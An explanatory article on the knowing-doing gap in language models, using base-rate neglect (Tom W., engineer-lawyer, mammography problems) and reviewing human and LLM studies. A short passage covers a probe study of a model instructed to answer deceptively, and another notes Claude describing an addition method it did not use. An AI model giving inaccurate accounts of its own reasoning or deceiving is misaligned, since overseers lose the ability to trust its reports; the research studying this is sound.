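# Do language models apply what they know when they make judgments?

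## What does it mean for a model to know a fact and not use it?

A language model can state a fact correctly when asked and then make a judgment that doesn't take the fact into account. Researchers call this a knowing-doing gap. According to *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), the term comes from Pfeffer and Sutton, who wrote about companies in 2000, and Schmied and colleagues applied it to language models in 2025.

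A case from August 2024 shows a model knowing a fact and not using it. In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and Rui (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what share of US graduate students were in agricultural and veterinary science. Its answers averaged between 2% and 4%, depending on which other fields the question listed. In separate conversations, they described a graduate student named Adam, a quiet and intelligent boy who loved animals, was curious about plants and enjoyed puzzles, and asked how likely he was to be in that field. Those answers averaged between 44% and 70%.

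### What the answer should have been

The base rate, or prior probability, is how common something is in the relevant group before anyone knows anything about the individual case. Here it is the 3% or so of graduate students who are in agricultural and veterinary science. The diagnosticity of the evidence, or likelihood ratio, is how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false: how many times likelier a student in that field is to fit Adam's description than a student in some other field. The posterior probability is the probability of the hypothesis once one has taken the evidence into account. Bayes' rule connects the three, and it is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not:

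posterior odds = prior odds × diagnosticity

Suppose the base rate is 3% and the description is four times as likely to fit a student in the field as one outside it. The prior odds of 3 to 97 then become 12 to 97, which is a probability of 12/109, or about 11%. Counting students gives the same result. Of 1,000 graduate students, 30 are in the field and 970 are not. If the description fits 40% of the 30 and 10% of the 970, it fits 12 students in the field and 97 outside it, and Adam could be any of these 109.

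Base-rate neglect means giving the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires, or none. Someone who ignores the base rate entirely in effect starts from even odds, and four times 1/1 is 4/1, a probability of 80%. Someone who gives it some weight, but too little, arrives at a probability between 11% and 80%.

Starting from 3%, the formula gives GPT-4o's highest figure, 70%, only if the description is about 75 times more likely to fit a student of agriculture and veterinary science than a student in another field. Even if it fit every student in the field, it could fit at most about one in 75 of the others, and bright, quiet people who like animals and puzzles are surely more common than that.

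### How a model arrives at an answer

Training adjusts a network's weights, which are the strengths of its billions of connections, until the network predicts text well. Whatever the model has learned about graduate enrolment is spread through those weights rather than stored in a table. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, the model turns the words of a question into long lists of numbers, called activations. These pass through many layers of computation, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text.

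If the model answers at once, it has to combine everything that bears on Adam's probability within its layers before it produces the first digit. Models can combine some facts this way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Activity representing "Dallas is in Texas" came first and fed into activity representing "the capital of Texas is Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using the state to find the capital.

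The alternative is a chain of thought, which is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Reasoning models are trained to write a long one before every answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this lets systems solve harder problems by breaking them into smaller steps, but it takes more computation, and the chains can be irrelevant or repetitive. In Adam's case, once the model has written "about 3% of graduate students", those words are part of the input from which it computes its final number. But the model has to write them first, and a question about Adam's personality doesn't require that.

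Whether a model recalls a fact it has stored depends a good deal on the text that comes before. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it when given the passage leading up to it. Then they asked about the same fact without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions (where did Oasis play its first gig, and which band played its first gig there). GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, leading models of 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts. The models failed at least one of the four questions for 26–34% of the facts when answering without a chain of thought, and for 11–12% when answering with one. The wording of the question made no significant difference, but its direction did, and so did the rarity of the fact. Gemini-3-Pro had stored nearly as many facts from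 little-read pages as from popular ones, but could recall only 63% of the stored rare facts, compared with 85% of the stored popular ones.

Recalling a single fact needs no working out, so it is a little odd that writing before answering helps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons in *Thinking to Recall*. One is the extra computation. When they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." over and over, accuracy on one set of hard factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The other reason is that the model writes down related facts, which make the right one easier to retrieve. But chains of thought that contained invented facts led to wrong answers more often.

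### Four failures that look the same from outside

A bad estimate for Adam could have several causes, and the number alone doesn't show which. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a study of models that choose a sequence of actions in a task, found that the knowing-doing gap was the main source of error in every strong system it tested, and that the gap was more than one phenomenon.

The model may never have learned the base rate, in which case there is no gap between what it knows and what it uses. Asking it directly for the figure will usually show this.

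The model may have learned the base rate but failed to recall it while judging Adam. It then works with no figure or a wrong one. If it used 20% instead of 3%, with a diagnosticity of four, it could apply Bayes' rule correctly and still arrive at 50%.

Alternatively, the model may recall the 3% figure but give it the wrong weight, which is base-rate neglect in the strict sense. A chain of thought can show this, for instance when it includes the fact that the field is small but the answer is still 70% because Adam loves animals.

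The last possibility is that the model used the fact internally and did not report it. If its explanation mentions only Adam's character, a reader may conclude that the model ignored the base rate, even though the base rate shaped the number. Explanations are poor evidence of which facts a model used. Anthropic found that Claude added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A related case is latent knowledge, which is information that a model holds internally but does not report. This information may never affect the answer.

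### Looking inside with a probe

Researchers often use a probe to find information that a model holds but does not report. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a label such as "true" or "false". Researchers set the weights using labeled examples, then test the probe on new ones.

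In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model knows the answer to a question, such as who wrote a certain book. They collected right and wrong answers and defined the model's knowledge as the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer got the higher score. They scored the answers in two ways, using the probabilities the model assigned to the words in each answer and using a probe trained on other questions. In three small models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B), the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the model's own probabilities did. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

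The contrast can look even starker in applied settings. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B ranked hazardous medical cases above harmless ones 98.2% of the time, while the model's written answers identified 45.1% of the hazards. The first figure measures ranking, while the second also depends on how readily the model raises an alarm, so the study should not have subtracted one from the other to report a 53-point gap.

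A more basic limit is that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions, this does not show that the model relies on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma-2-9B relied on what a truth probe detected when the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They split the activations into thousands of components and deleted some. Deleting components that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed 13–27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for components that mattered mainly to the probe and 1% for random ones. On statements they had not used to select the components, the contrast was smaller, 12% against 8.5%. So part of what a probe detects may have little to do with the answer, and only an intervention, like the swap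 of Texas for California, can show which part.

### How a paired test works

Most studies of the gap look only at the model's answers, not its internals, and ask it two questions about the same item. A direct question asks for the fact, such as "What share of graduate students are in this field?" An application question, such as "How likely is Adam to be in this field?", does not ask for the fact, but its correct answer depends on it. The two questions should be asked in separate conversations, because the answer to the direct question would otherwise remind the model of the fact. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), which tests whether models notice that a source is misreporting results, used pairs of prompts that were identical up to the line with the question.

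Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 direct questions correctly, but only 50 of the 100 matching application questions. Even if it can state the fact behind all 50 of its successes, there are 45 other items where it stated the fact and did not apply it. In general, the share of such items is at least the accuracy on direct questions minus the accuracy on application questions. Here the share is between 45% and 50%, because the model failed only 50 application questions. The totals narrow the range this much only when direct accuracy is close to perfect. With accuracies of 60% and 50%, the share could be anything from 10% to 50%, and one would have to compare the answers item by item.

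*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) compares how accurately models recognise what a character in a story knows or believes with how accurately they predict the character's behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, recognised the knowledge or belief 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, so it must have done the first and failed at the second in at least 70% of the stories. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) instead scores a model's use of a concept only where the model has defined that concept correctly.

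Guessing complicates both methods. Random guessing gets about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so a model with that score may not be applying the fact at all. Mancoridis and colleagues correct for this by doubling the error rate on such questions, so that guessing gives a rate of 1. Their overall rate of 0.55 for recognising examples of a concept therefore means that a little over a quarter of the answers were wrong.

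A wrong answer to an application question can show that a model failed to use a fact only if the right answer depends on that fact. With a diagnosticity of four, raising the base rate from 3% to 30% moves the correct answer for Adam from 11% to 63%, so the question is a fair test. With a diagnosticity of 1,000, the correct answers would be 97% and nearly 100%, and a model that ignored base rates would pass. Another check is to supply the fact and see whether the judgment improves. When Saxena and colleagues reminded Llama-3.1-8B to consider the character's mental state, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. They warn that such an improvement shows only that ordinary questioning understates what a model can do, not that the model already had all the knowledge it needed.

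A test also needs items where the right answer is that there is no problem. A model that gave every student a low probability would do very well on Adam without understanding the problem. If 40% of graduate students were in the field, the same description should raise the probability to 73%, and a model that lowered it would be wrong. Likewise, a model that calls every source a liar will catch all the liars, and only including honest sources can show that it isn't distinguishing between the two.

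Because models choose their words partly at random, one answer per question is not enough to show that a model knows a fact but doesn't use it. A model might answer every question correctly 70% of the time, whether the question asks for a fact directly or requires applying it. If we ask each question once, the model will state the fact but fail to apply it on about 21% of pairs, and do the reverse just as often, even though it is equally good at both. Li and Rui asked each model each of their questions about Adam at least 150 times and averaged the answers, while Calderon and colleagues took eight answers per question and required a majority to be right.

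Finally, the model has to be able to understand the task. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* checked this by putting the answer in the prompt and requiring 90% accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62% on the question about the source's honesty, so the study did not interpret the rest of that model's results.

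## What did experiments on people show about base-rate neglect?

Psychologists had studied base-rate neglect in people for about half a century before anyone tested language models for it. The question about Adam has the same form as one of their oldest problems. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) proposed that people judge how likely someone is to belong to a group by how much that person resembles a typical member. They called this shortcut representativeness. Jack's resemblance to a typical engineer is the same whether engineers are common or rare, so anyone who judges by resemblance alone ignores the base rate.

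### Engineers and lawyers

In one experiment, the researchers told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that the descriptions were of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful and ambitious father of four who had no interest in politics and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

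The design works without anyone having to know how strong the evidence about Jack is. Both groups read the same description, so the evidence is equally strong for both, and only the prior odds differ. The second group's posterior odds should therefore be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, times the first group's. For example, if the right answer is 50% with 30 engineers, it is 84% with 70.

The actual averages were 50% and 55%. The difference was statistically significant, so people didn't ignore the base rate completely, but they came close. When the researchers asked about a man drawn at random and gave no description, the typical answers were 30% and 70%, which are correct. They also described a well-liked and able man called Dick without hinting at his profession. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both groups, so even an uninformative description led people to ignore the base rate.

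People seem to have done somewhat better in a recent rerun than in 1973. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey designed for simulating its respondents by computer, more than 2,000 people answered the question about Jack. The average answer was 52% when the group had 30 engineers and 68% when it had 70, and a later round gave similar figures. If 52% was right for the first group, the second answer should have been about 86%. The higher base rate roughly doubled people's odds, when it should have multiplied them by more than five. The comparison with 1973 is loose because the older averages cover five descriptions and these cover only Jack.

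### Tom W.

The engineer-lawyer problem states the base rate. In the Tom W. problem, people have to supply it from memory.

Kahneman and Tversky used three separate groups. They asked 69 people to estimate what percentage of US graduate students were in each of nine fields. Another 65 people read a sketch of a man called Tom W. and ranked the fields by how similar he was to a typical student in each. The sketch described him as intelligent but uncreative, a man who likes order and neat systems, makes corny puns and has little sympathy for others. The third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, read the same sketch, learned that a psychologist had written it when Tom was in high school, and ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them now. The table gives the average answers. A rank of 1 means the most similar or most likely field.

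| Field | Estimated share of students | Similarity rank | Likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
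| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |

The last two columns are nearly the same. The correlation between likelihood and similarity was 0.97, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between likelihood and estimated base rate was −0.65, so people tended to rank the smaller fields as more likely. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although the base-rate group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science.

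That could still be correct if the sketch were more than three times as likely to fit a computer scientist. But the psychology students didn't trust this kind of sketch, which was based on projective tests, where people respond to ambiguous material such as inkblots. They estimated that predictions from such tests would pick the right field out of nine 23% of the time. Always picking the largest field would be right 20% of the time, according to the base-rate group's figures.

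The −0.65 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tom resembles students in small fields, so even someone who weighed the base rates properly might rank some small fields high. A follow-up addressed this with five other descriptions. For each one, judged likelihood again followed similarity closely, with correlations from 0.88 to 0.96. The correlation with base rates ran from −0.35 to 0.62, depending on whether the boy described resembled students in a small field or a large one. The researchers also told some participants that such predictions were right about 55% of the time and others that they were right about 27% of the time. Participants given the lower figure were less confident in their first choice (56% on average, compared with 70%), but their rankings were no closer to the base rates.

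The participants then ranked the fields for a sixth student, Don, about whom they learned nothing. These rankings had a correlation of 0.74 with the estimated base rates, so the participants had a fair idea of which fields were large and used it when they had no other information. The same people had just left the base rates out for the other five students.

This makes the Tom W. problem the closer parallel to cases where people don't use what they know. Someone who neglects the 30 engineers has misjudged how much a stated number matters. Someone who neglects the size of computer science may have made the same mistake, or may never have thought about the field's size, because the question doesn't mention it. Using separate groups also meant that the people making predictions weren't reminded of the base rates. But Kahneman and Tversky then had to assume that these people knew roughly what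 the base-rate group knew. With a language model, a researcher can avoid that assumption by asking the same model both questions.

Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in an earlier version of *On the Psychology of Prediction*, report that they then told the psychology students that Tom was in fact training to teach handicapped children and asked them to explain his choice. Only 24% mentioned that the sketch might be inaccurate. Most explained the choice by something in the sketch, such as Tom's deep moral sense.

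### What a positive test means

Doctors face the same problem when a test comes back positive. In the standard example, 1% of women who have a mammogram have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false positive for 9.6% of women without cancer. A positive result is therefore 80/9.6, or about 8.3, times as likely in a woman with cancer as in a woman without it. The prior odds of 1 to 99 become 8.3 to 99, so a woman who tests positive has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer.

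Most doctors give a far higher figure. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in a column for the Association for Psychological Science, recalls David Eddy's 1982 report that about 95 of 100 physicians put the probability at around 75%. That is close to 80%, the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive, so many of them may have confused this with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. Psychologists call this confusion the inverse fallacy. But *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology* asked radiologists about the output of software that flags possible tumours, and found that neither the inverse fallacy nor neglect of the base rate fully accounted for their errors. Doctors also don't all make the same mistake. When Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 24 physicians a similar problem about colon cancer, with a correct answer of about 5%, the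 answers ranged from 1% to 99%.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage attribute base-rate neglect to the use of percentages. They propose using natural frequencies instead, which are counts of cases from a single sample. For example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 test positive. So 8 of the about 103 women with a positive result have cancer. The arithmetic is easier because the counts 8 and 95 already reflect how rare cancer is, and one only has to compare them. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995), students reasoned correctly about 16% of the time when problems gave percentages in the usual form, and 46% of the time when they gave the same information as counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report a similar change among physicians, from 10% to 46%, and counts helped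 on all four diagnostic problems.

Such a big improvement from a change of wording suggests that much of the difficulty of the mammography problem is in working out the answer rather than seeing that the base rate matters. But more than half of the answers were still wrong. The format also can't fully explain the older results, because the engineer-lawyer problem gave its base rate as a count (30 engineers and 70 lawyers) and the Tom W. problem contained no numbers to convert.

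In practice, doctors often have to estimate the base rate themselves, as people did for Tom W. *Overestimation of test effects in clinical judgment* asked 50 health professionals to estimate how likely a patient with a breast lump was to have cancer before a mammogram, how accurate the test was, and how likely cancer was afterwards. The professionals gave the test result too much weight. Because the knowledge and the judgment came from the same person, this is a stricter comparison than one between groups.

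### The curriculum committee

Experts, too, can fail to use what they know when they make a judgment, as Kahneman relates in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he put together a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year he asked everyone to write down privately how much longer the work would take. The estimates, including one from Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development, ran from one and a half to two and a half years.

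Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams had done from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that this team was slightly below average. Kahneman writes that until that question, "there was no connection in his mind" between those teams and Fox's own forecast. The team finished the book eight years later, and nobody ever used it.

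Fox knew the individual cases but worked out the failure rate only when someone asked for it, which seemed to embarrass him. His failure resembles not recalling a fact more than not giving it enough weight. The team's failure was different, because everyone had heard the figures by then, and after talking for a few minutes they still carried on as before.

This is only an anecdote, and its details differ slightly between versions. *Kahneman's planning anecdote*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes another version in which the chance of failure was 50%. Kahneman thinks it was luck that the book took almost exactly as long as the other cases suggested, though he recommends starting a forecast from similar cases, which he calls the outside view.

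Kahneman and Tversky had already described a better documented case. Officers who selected candidates for the Israeli army predicted each successful candidate's final grade in officer training. They knew from research that the correlation between such predictions and the results was only 0.2 to 0.4. With correlations that low, most predictions should have stayed close to the average. But in more than 200 cases, the officers' predictions were spread out almost exactly as widely as the real grades, except that they predicted too few failures.

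### How general is the neglect?

Jonathan Koehler argued in a 1996 review that psychologists had overstated base-rate neglect. On his reading of the experiments, people usually give base rates some weight, depending on how the problem presents them. He also doubted that psychologists could learn much from laboratory problems about ordinary judgment, where it is often unclear which base rate applies. Jack could count as one of 100 professionals, but also as a man of 45 or an amateur carpenter, and the share of engineers may differ in each group.

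The engineer-lawyer results support the claim that people partly use base rates, and other experiments show that neglect depends heavily on how the problem is presented. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* reviews this research and reports that neglect shrinks considerably when participants watch someone draw the description at random or draw it themselves. The base rate is relevant only if the draw was random. If a participant suspects that a psychologist picked Jack because he sounds like an engineer, ignoring the 30 and the 70 is sensible. Participants may also assume that an experimenter who provides a paragraph about Jack wants them to use it.

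Whether people neglect base rates also depends on how a problem presents causes. In the taxi problem, 15% of a city's taxis are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a blue taxi was in an accident. Most people say the probability that the taxi was blue is 80%, but it is 41%. *Why Does Rubin's Vase Differ Radically From Optical Illusions* recounts Icek Ajzen's finding that people do use the base rate when it has a causal link to the accident, as it would if one company's drivers were more reckless. Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum extended this in 2007, arguing that people reason with a mental model of causes and cannot fit an unexplained false-positive rate into it. When they changed the mammography problem so that harmless cysts caused the false positives, more people got it right.

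So the wording of a single problem can make people look much worse, or much better, than they are. But people still neglect base rates to some extent when a problem has no stereotypes or confusing text. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, participants saw coloured beads from a hidden box one at a time, and after each bead they gave the probability that the box was the blue one rather than the green one. They gave too little weight to what they had already concluded and too much to the latest beads. The study suggests that people hold their earlier beliefs imprecisely.

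### Do people notice the base rate they override?

Someone who picks "engineer" despite the base rate may have missed its conflict with the description, or may have noticed it and gone with the description anyway. To test this, researchers compare problems where the description and the base rate point to different groups with problems where they point to the same group.

The 63 participants in *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* chose the larger group 98% of the time when the description agreed with it and 10% of the time when it didn't. The study also included three neutral problems to check that people knew the base-rate rule. All but one participant got at least one right, but someone guessing between two answers would do so 88% of the time. A more informative result is that 40% got all three right, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing.

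Pennycook, Trippas and colleagues (2014), in *Base Rates*, asked people to answer either from their beliefs about the person described or from the base rate. When the two conflicted, people were slower and less confident, to about the same extent under either instruction. The base rate therefore affected them even when they were told to go by the description. This suggests that people take in the base rate quickly and without much effort, and that at least some neglect happens afterwards, when they weigh it against the description.

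### Different people, different rules

Averages can hide differences in how people approach these problems. In *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022) pointed out that almost all the evidence came from problems like the mammography one, with a very low base rate, a high detection rate and few false positives. They tested a much wider range of numbers and analysed each participant separately. Neglect also appeared outside the usual problems, but participants split into a group that ignored the base rate almost entirely and a group that took almost full account of it.

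Bayes' rule best described the second group's judgments, while a weighted sum of the numbers best described the first group's. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) explain in *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats* that adding goes wrong because Bayes' rule multiplies. A simple average of a 1% base rate and an 80% detection rate is about 40%, and no reasonable weighting of the two lowers the answer as much as a rare condition should. They suggested giving people logarithms, because adding the logarithms of two numbers is equivalent to multiplying them.

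*Heterogeneity of Rules in Bayesian Reasoning* notes that if everyone used the same process, their answers should cluster around one value. Two clusters suggest that people use different rules, and an average that falls between them may not describe anyone.

In *Computational Modeling of Heuristic and Base-rate Integration in Reasoning*, Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2025) gave 151 people 240 quick problems each. One problem, for example, asked whether a "muscular" person from a room of 50 bodybuilders and 950 accountants was more likely to be a bodybuilder or an accountant. The researchers varied the group sizes and the strength of the stereotype. About 54% of participants went mainly by the stereotype, 17% went mainly by the base rate, and 28% used both.

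They then fitted a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up over time until it reaches a threshold. A weighted sum of the stereotype and the base rate determines how fast the evidence builds up and in which direction. If people give the base rate almost no weight, a higher threshold only makes them spend longer accumulating the same one-sided evidence, so the model predicts that thinking longer won't help them much. These people's confidence didn't reflect the base rate either, which seems inconsistent with the idea that everyone notices when the stereotype and the base rate conflict.

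*Prompting deliberation increases base-rate use* (Obrecht and Chesney, 2016) found, in a sample of 438 students, that encouraging people to deliberate did make them use base rates more. The two results are compatible if the increase came mostly from people who already gave the base rate some weight. The prompt may also have made people think of the base rate when they otherwise wouldn't have. The drift diffusion model can't account for that second possibility, because it keeps each person's weights fixed however long they think.

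### What a fair test of a model needs

The Tom W. study is a good basic design for testing a model. A researcher can ask the model, in separate conversations, how many students are in each field, how closely Adam resembles the students in each, and how likely he is to be in each. Without the question about resemblance, the researcher could see that the model left out the base rate but not what it used instead. The test should also include a student like Don, who has no description, and one like Dick, whose description is worthless. A model that gets Don right and Dick wrong can use the base rate but drops it when given a description, even a worthless one.

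When the question states the base rate, the researcher can change it, keep the description the same and check whether the odds change by the right factor. When the model has to supply the base rate, the researcher can't do this, because nobody can change how many graduate students study agriculture. The researcher then needs some estimate of the description's diagnosticity, which is how strongly it points to one group. In *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*, Beucler, Purcell and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 rate how typical various traits were of various occupations, and the ratings agreed closely with people's. They also found that diagnosticity differs a great deal among widely used test problems, so in a study with only a handful of descriptions, an apparent difference in neglect may be a difference between descriptions. Because these ratings measure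 stereotypes, not how many nurses are actually kind, researchers can use them to check whether a model's judgment fits its own beliefs, but not whether it is correct.

The problems should vary the base rate and the strength of the evidence, and use both percentages and counts. They should also say how the person was chosen, so that a model has no reason to treat the person as a hand-picked example. Researchers should look at the spread of a model's answers as well as the average, since a model that answers 5% half the time and 75% the other half averages 40% without ever giving an answer close to it. They should also write new problems, because Tom W., Jack and the mammogram appear in many textbooks and web pages, and a model that answers 7.8% may have learned the solution from them.

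## Do models neglect base rates that they can state?

Leading models of 2024 neglected base rates that they could state, mostly when they had to judge for themselves how much a description of a person should count. The example of Adam, the graduate student whose field GPT-4o misjudged, comes from the last of three tests that Li and Rui ran in the summer of 2024. The first test gave every number needed to apply Bayes' rule, the second gave only the base rate, and the third gave no numbers.

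### When the question states every number

In the first test, 15 models answered 16 questions, most of them adapted from classic experiments. One question replaces the taxi in the taxi problem with a street attacker, whom a witness describes as tall. The numbers are unchanged (15% of people in the city are tall, and the witness is right 80% of the time), so the probability that the attacker was tall is still 41%. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large answered correctly every time, Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 86% of the time, and the older GPT-3.5 did so 2% of the time.

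The strong models did worse on two variants. In one, tall and short people are equally common but only 15% of attackers are tall, and the models averaged 75%. People, unlike these models, do better when the base rate has a causal link like this. In the other, a second witness, who is right 70% of the time, says that the attacker was short. The strong models scored only 39%, but the marking looks wrong. Li and Rui counted answers of about 41% as correct, but that is the answer without the second witness. If the witnesses err independently, the odds that the attacker was tall are 15/85 × 4 × 3/7, which gives a probability of 23%. Some answers marked wrong may therefore have been right.

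Newer models do well on such problems. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 24 new scenarios, each with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. For a test with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate, for example, the correct answers are 8%, 50% and 79%. Jhang measured the slope of the log odds of a model's answers against the log odds of the base rate. The slope is 1 if the model gives the base rate full weight and 0 if the model ignores it. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and even the small Qwen3-8B had slopes near 1 and small errors.

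The answer to these questions had to go on the last line, so the models could write out their working first. In a follow-up, Jhang put the numbers into a short story and switched off extended reasoning. GPT-4o mini's answers were wrong by an average of 11 percentage points, and Qwen3-8B's by 30. GPT-4o mini's error fell to 6 points when the prompt included an instruction to focus on updating the base rate. Both models are small and each condition had only four problems, so the results show little about leading models, but they suggest that how a question is presented still affects weaker models' answers.

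### Do models answer famous puzzles from memory?

Li and Rui kept the taxi problem's numbers, so a model that had read about the problem could have given 41% from memory. Jhang's scenarios were new, so memory is an unlikely explanation for the later results.

A model could also recognise the type of problem and do the calculation that goes with it. *CBEval* (2024) reports that GPT-4o identified one question as a test for the base-rate fallacy and answered it correctly, while most of the other leading models committed the fallacy. This is a legitimate method, but it only helps with questions that look like puzzles.

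This may explain why two studies of the same models disagree. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models ten questions about beliefs, taken from published psychology experiments. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five right and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also gave mostly rational answers. Yet all three strong models neglected base rates in questions that Li and Rui wrote themselves.

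The question that Bini and colleagues used to test for base-rate neglect is also nearly word for word the Linda problem, another of Tversky and Kahneman's. Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Seeing this doesn't require knowing how common bank tellers are, so a correct answer shows little about whether the model uses base rates, even if it worked the answer out rather than recalled it.

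*Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on a new problem with the same structure as the Linda problem, which the researchers had originally planned to use. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) gave ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard classic questions, including one on base rates, but first told each model to imagine being a human without reference materials. A model might make human errors because it followed this instruction well.

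Some recent models avoid the Linda error on new problems too. Jhang wrote new character sketches and asked about each statement in a separate conversation. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at its higher reasoning setting) gave the combined statement a lower probability than the less likely of its two parts.

### When the question states only the base rate

Li and Rui's second test is a version of the engineer-lawyer problem. In the prompt, psychologists have described 100 successful professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities, or the reverse. The model reads one description, drawn at random, of a man called Jason, and has to give the probability that he is a computer scientist. The prior odds are 3 in one version and 1/3 in the other, so for any description the posterior odds should be nine times as high with 75 computer scientists as with 25.

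One description gives no hint of Jason's field. Another fits the stereotype of a computer scientist, who enjoys coding and mathematical puzzles, and a third fits the stereotype of a humanities professor, who is imaginative, emotional and not very technical. The table gives the average answers for the computer-science stereotype and, for all three descriptions, the ratio of the odds, which should always be 9.

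| Model | Neutral: ratio | Computer science: answer with 75 | Computer science: answer with 25 | Computer science: ratio | Humanities: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 78% | 74% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 9.0 | 82% | 79% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.9 | 76% | 65% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.4 | 89% | 76% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Mistral Large | 3.0 | 84% | 77% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.0 | 88% | 83% | 1.5 | 1.6 |

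Four of the six models were at or near 9 for the neutral description, but none came close for either stereotype.

In the human experiments, where the correct ratio is 5.44, people averaged about 2 for stereotyped descriptions. On a log scale, that is about 40% of the way from ignoring the base rate to using it fully. For the computer-science stereotype, Gemini 1.5 Pro got about as far, but the other five models got only 8% to 24% of the way. With a neutral description, people did hardly any better (2.3), whereas most of the models were correct. So people partly ignored the base rate whatever the description said, while most of the models used it fully when the description was neutral but hardly at all when it pointed to a field.

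A correct answer for the neutral description may be only weak evidence that a model uses base rates, though. The answer is the percentage of computer scientists, which the model can copy from the question.

GPT-4o's answers for the computer-science stereotype also contradict each other. Its answer of 78% when the group has 75 computer scientists would mean that the description multiplies the odds by 1.2, but its answer of 74% when the group has 25 would mean that the same description multiplies them by 8.5.

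Changing one word fixed this. When Li and Rui asked GPT-4o to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it, the answers became 95% and 67%, and the ratio rose from 1.25 to 10. Both answers imply that the description multiplies the odds by about 6. Asking for the "posterior" or the "posterior probability" worked about as well. For the humanities stereotype, the three wordings raised the ratio from 1 to between 8.5 and 11.7.

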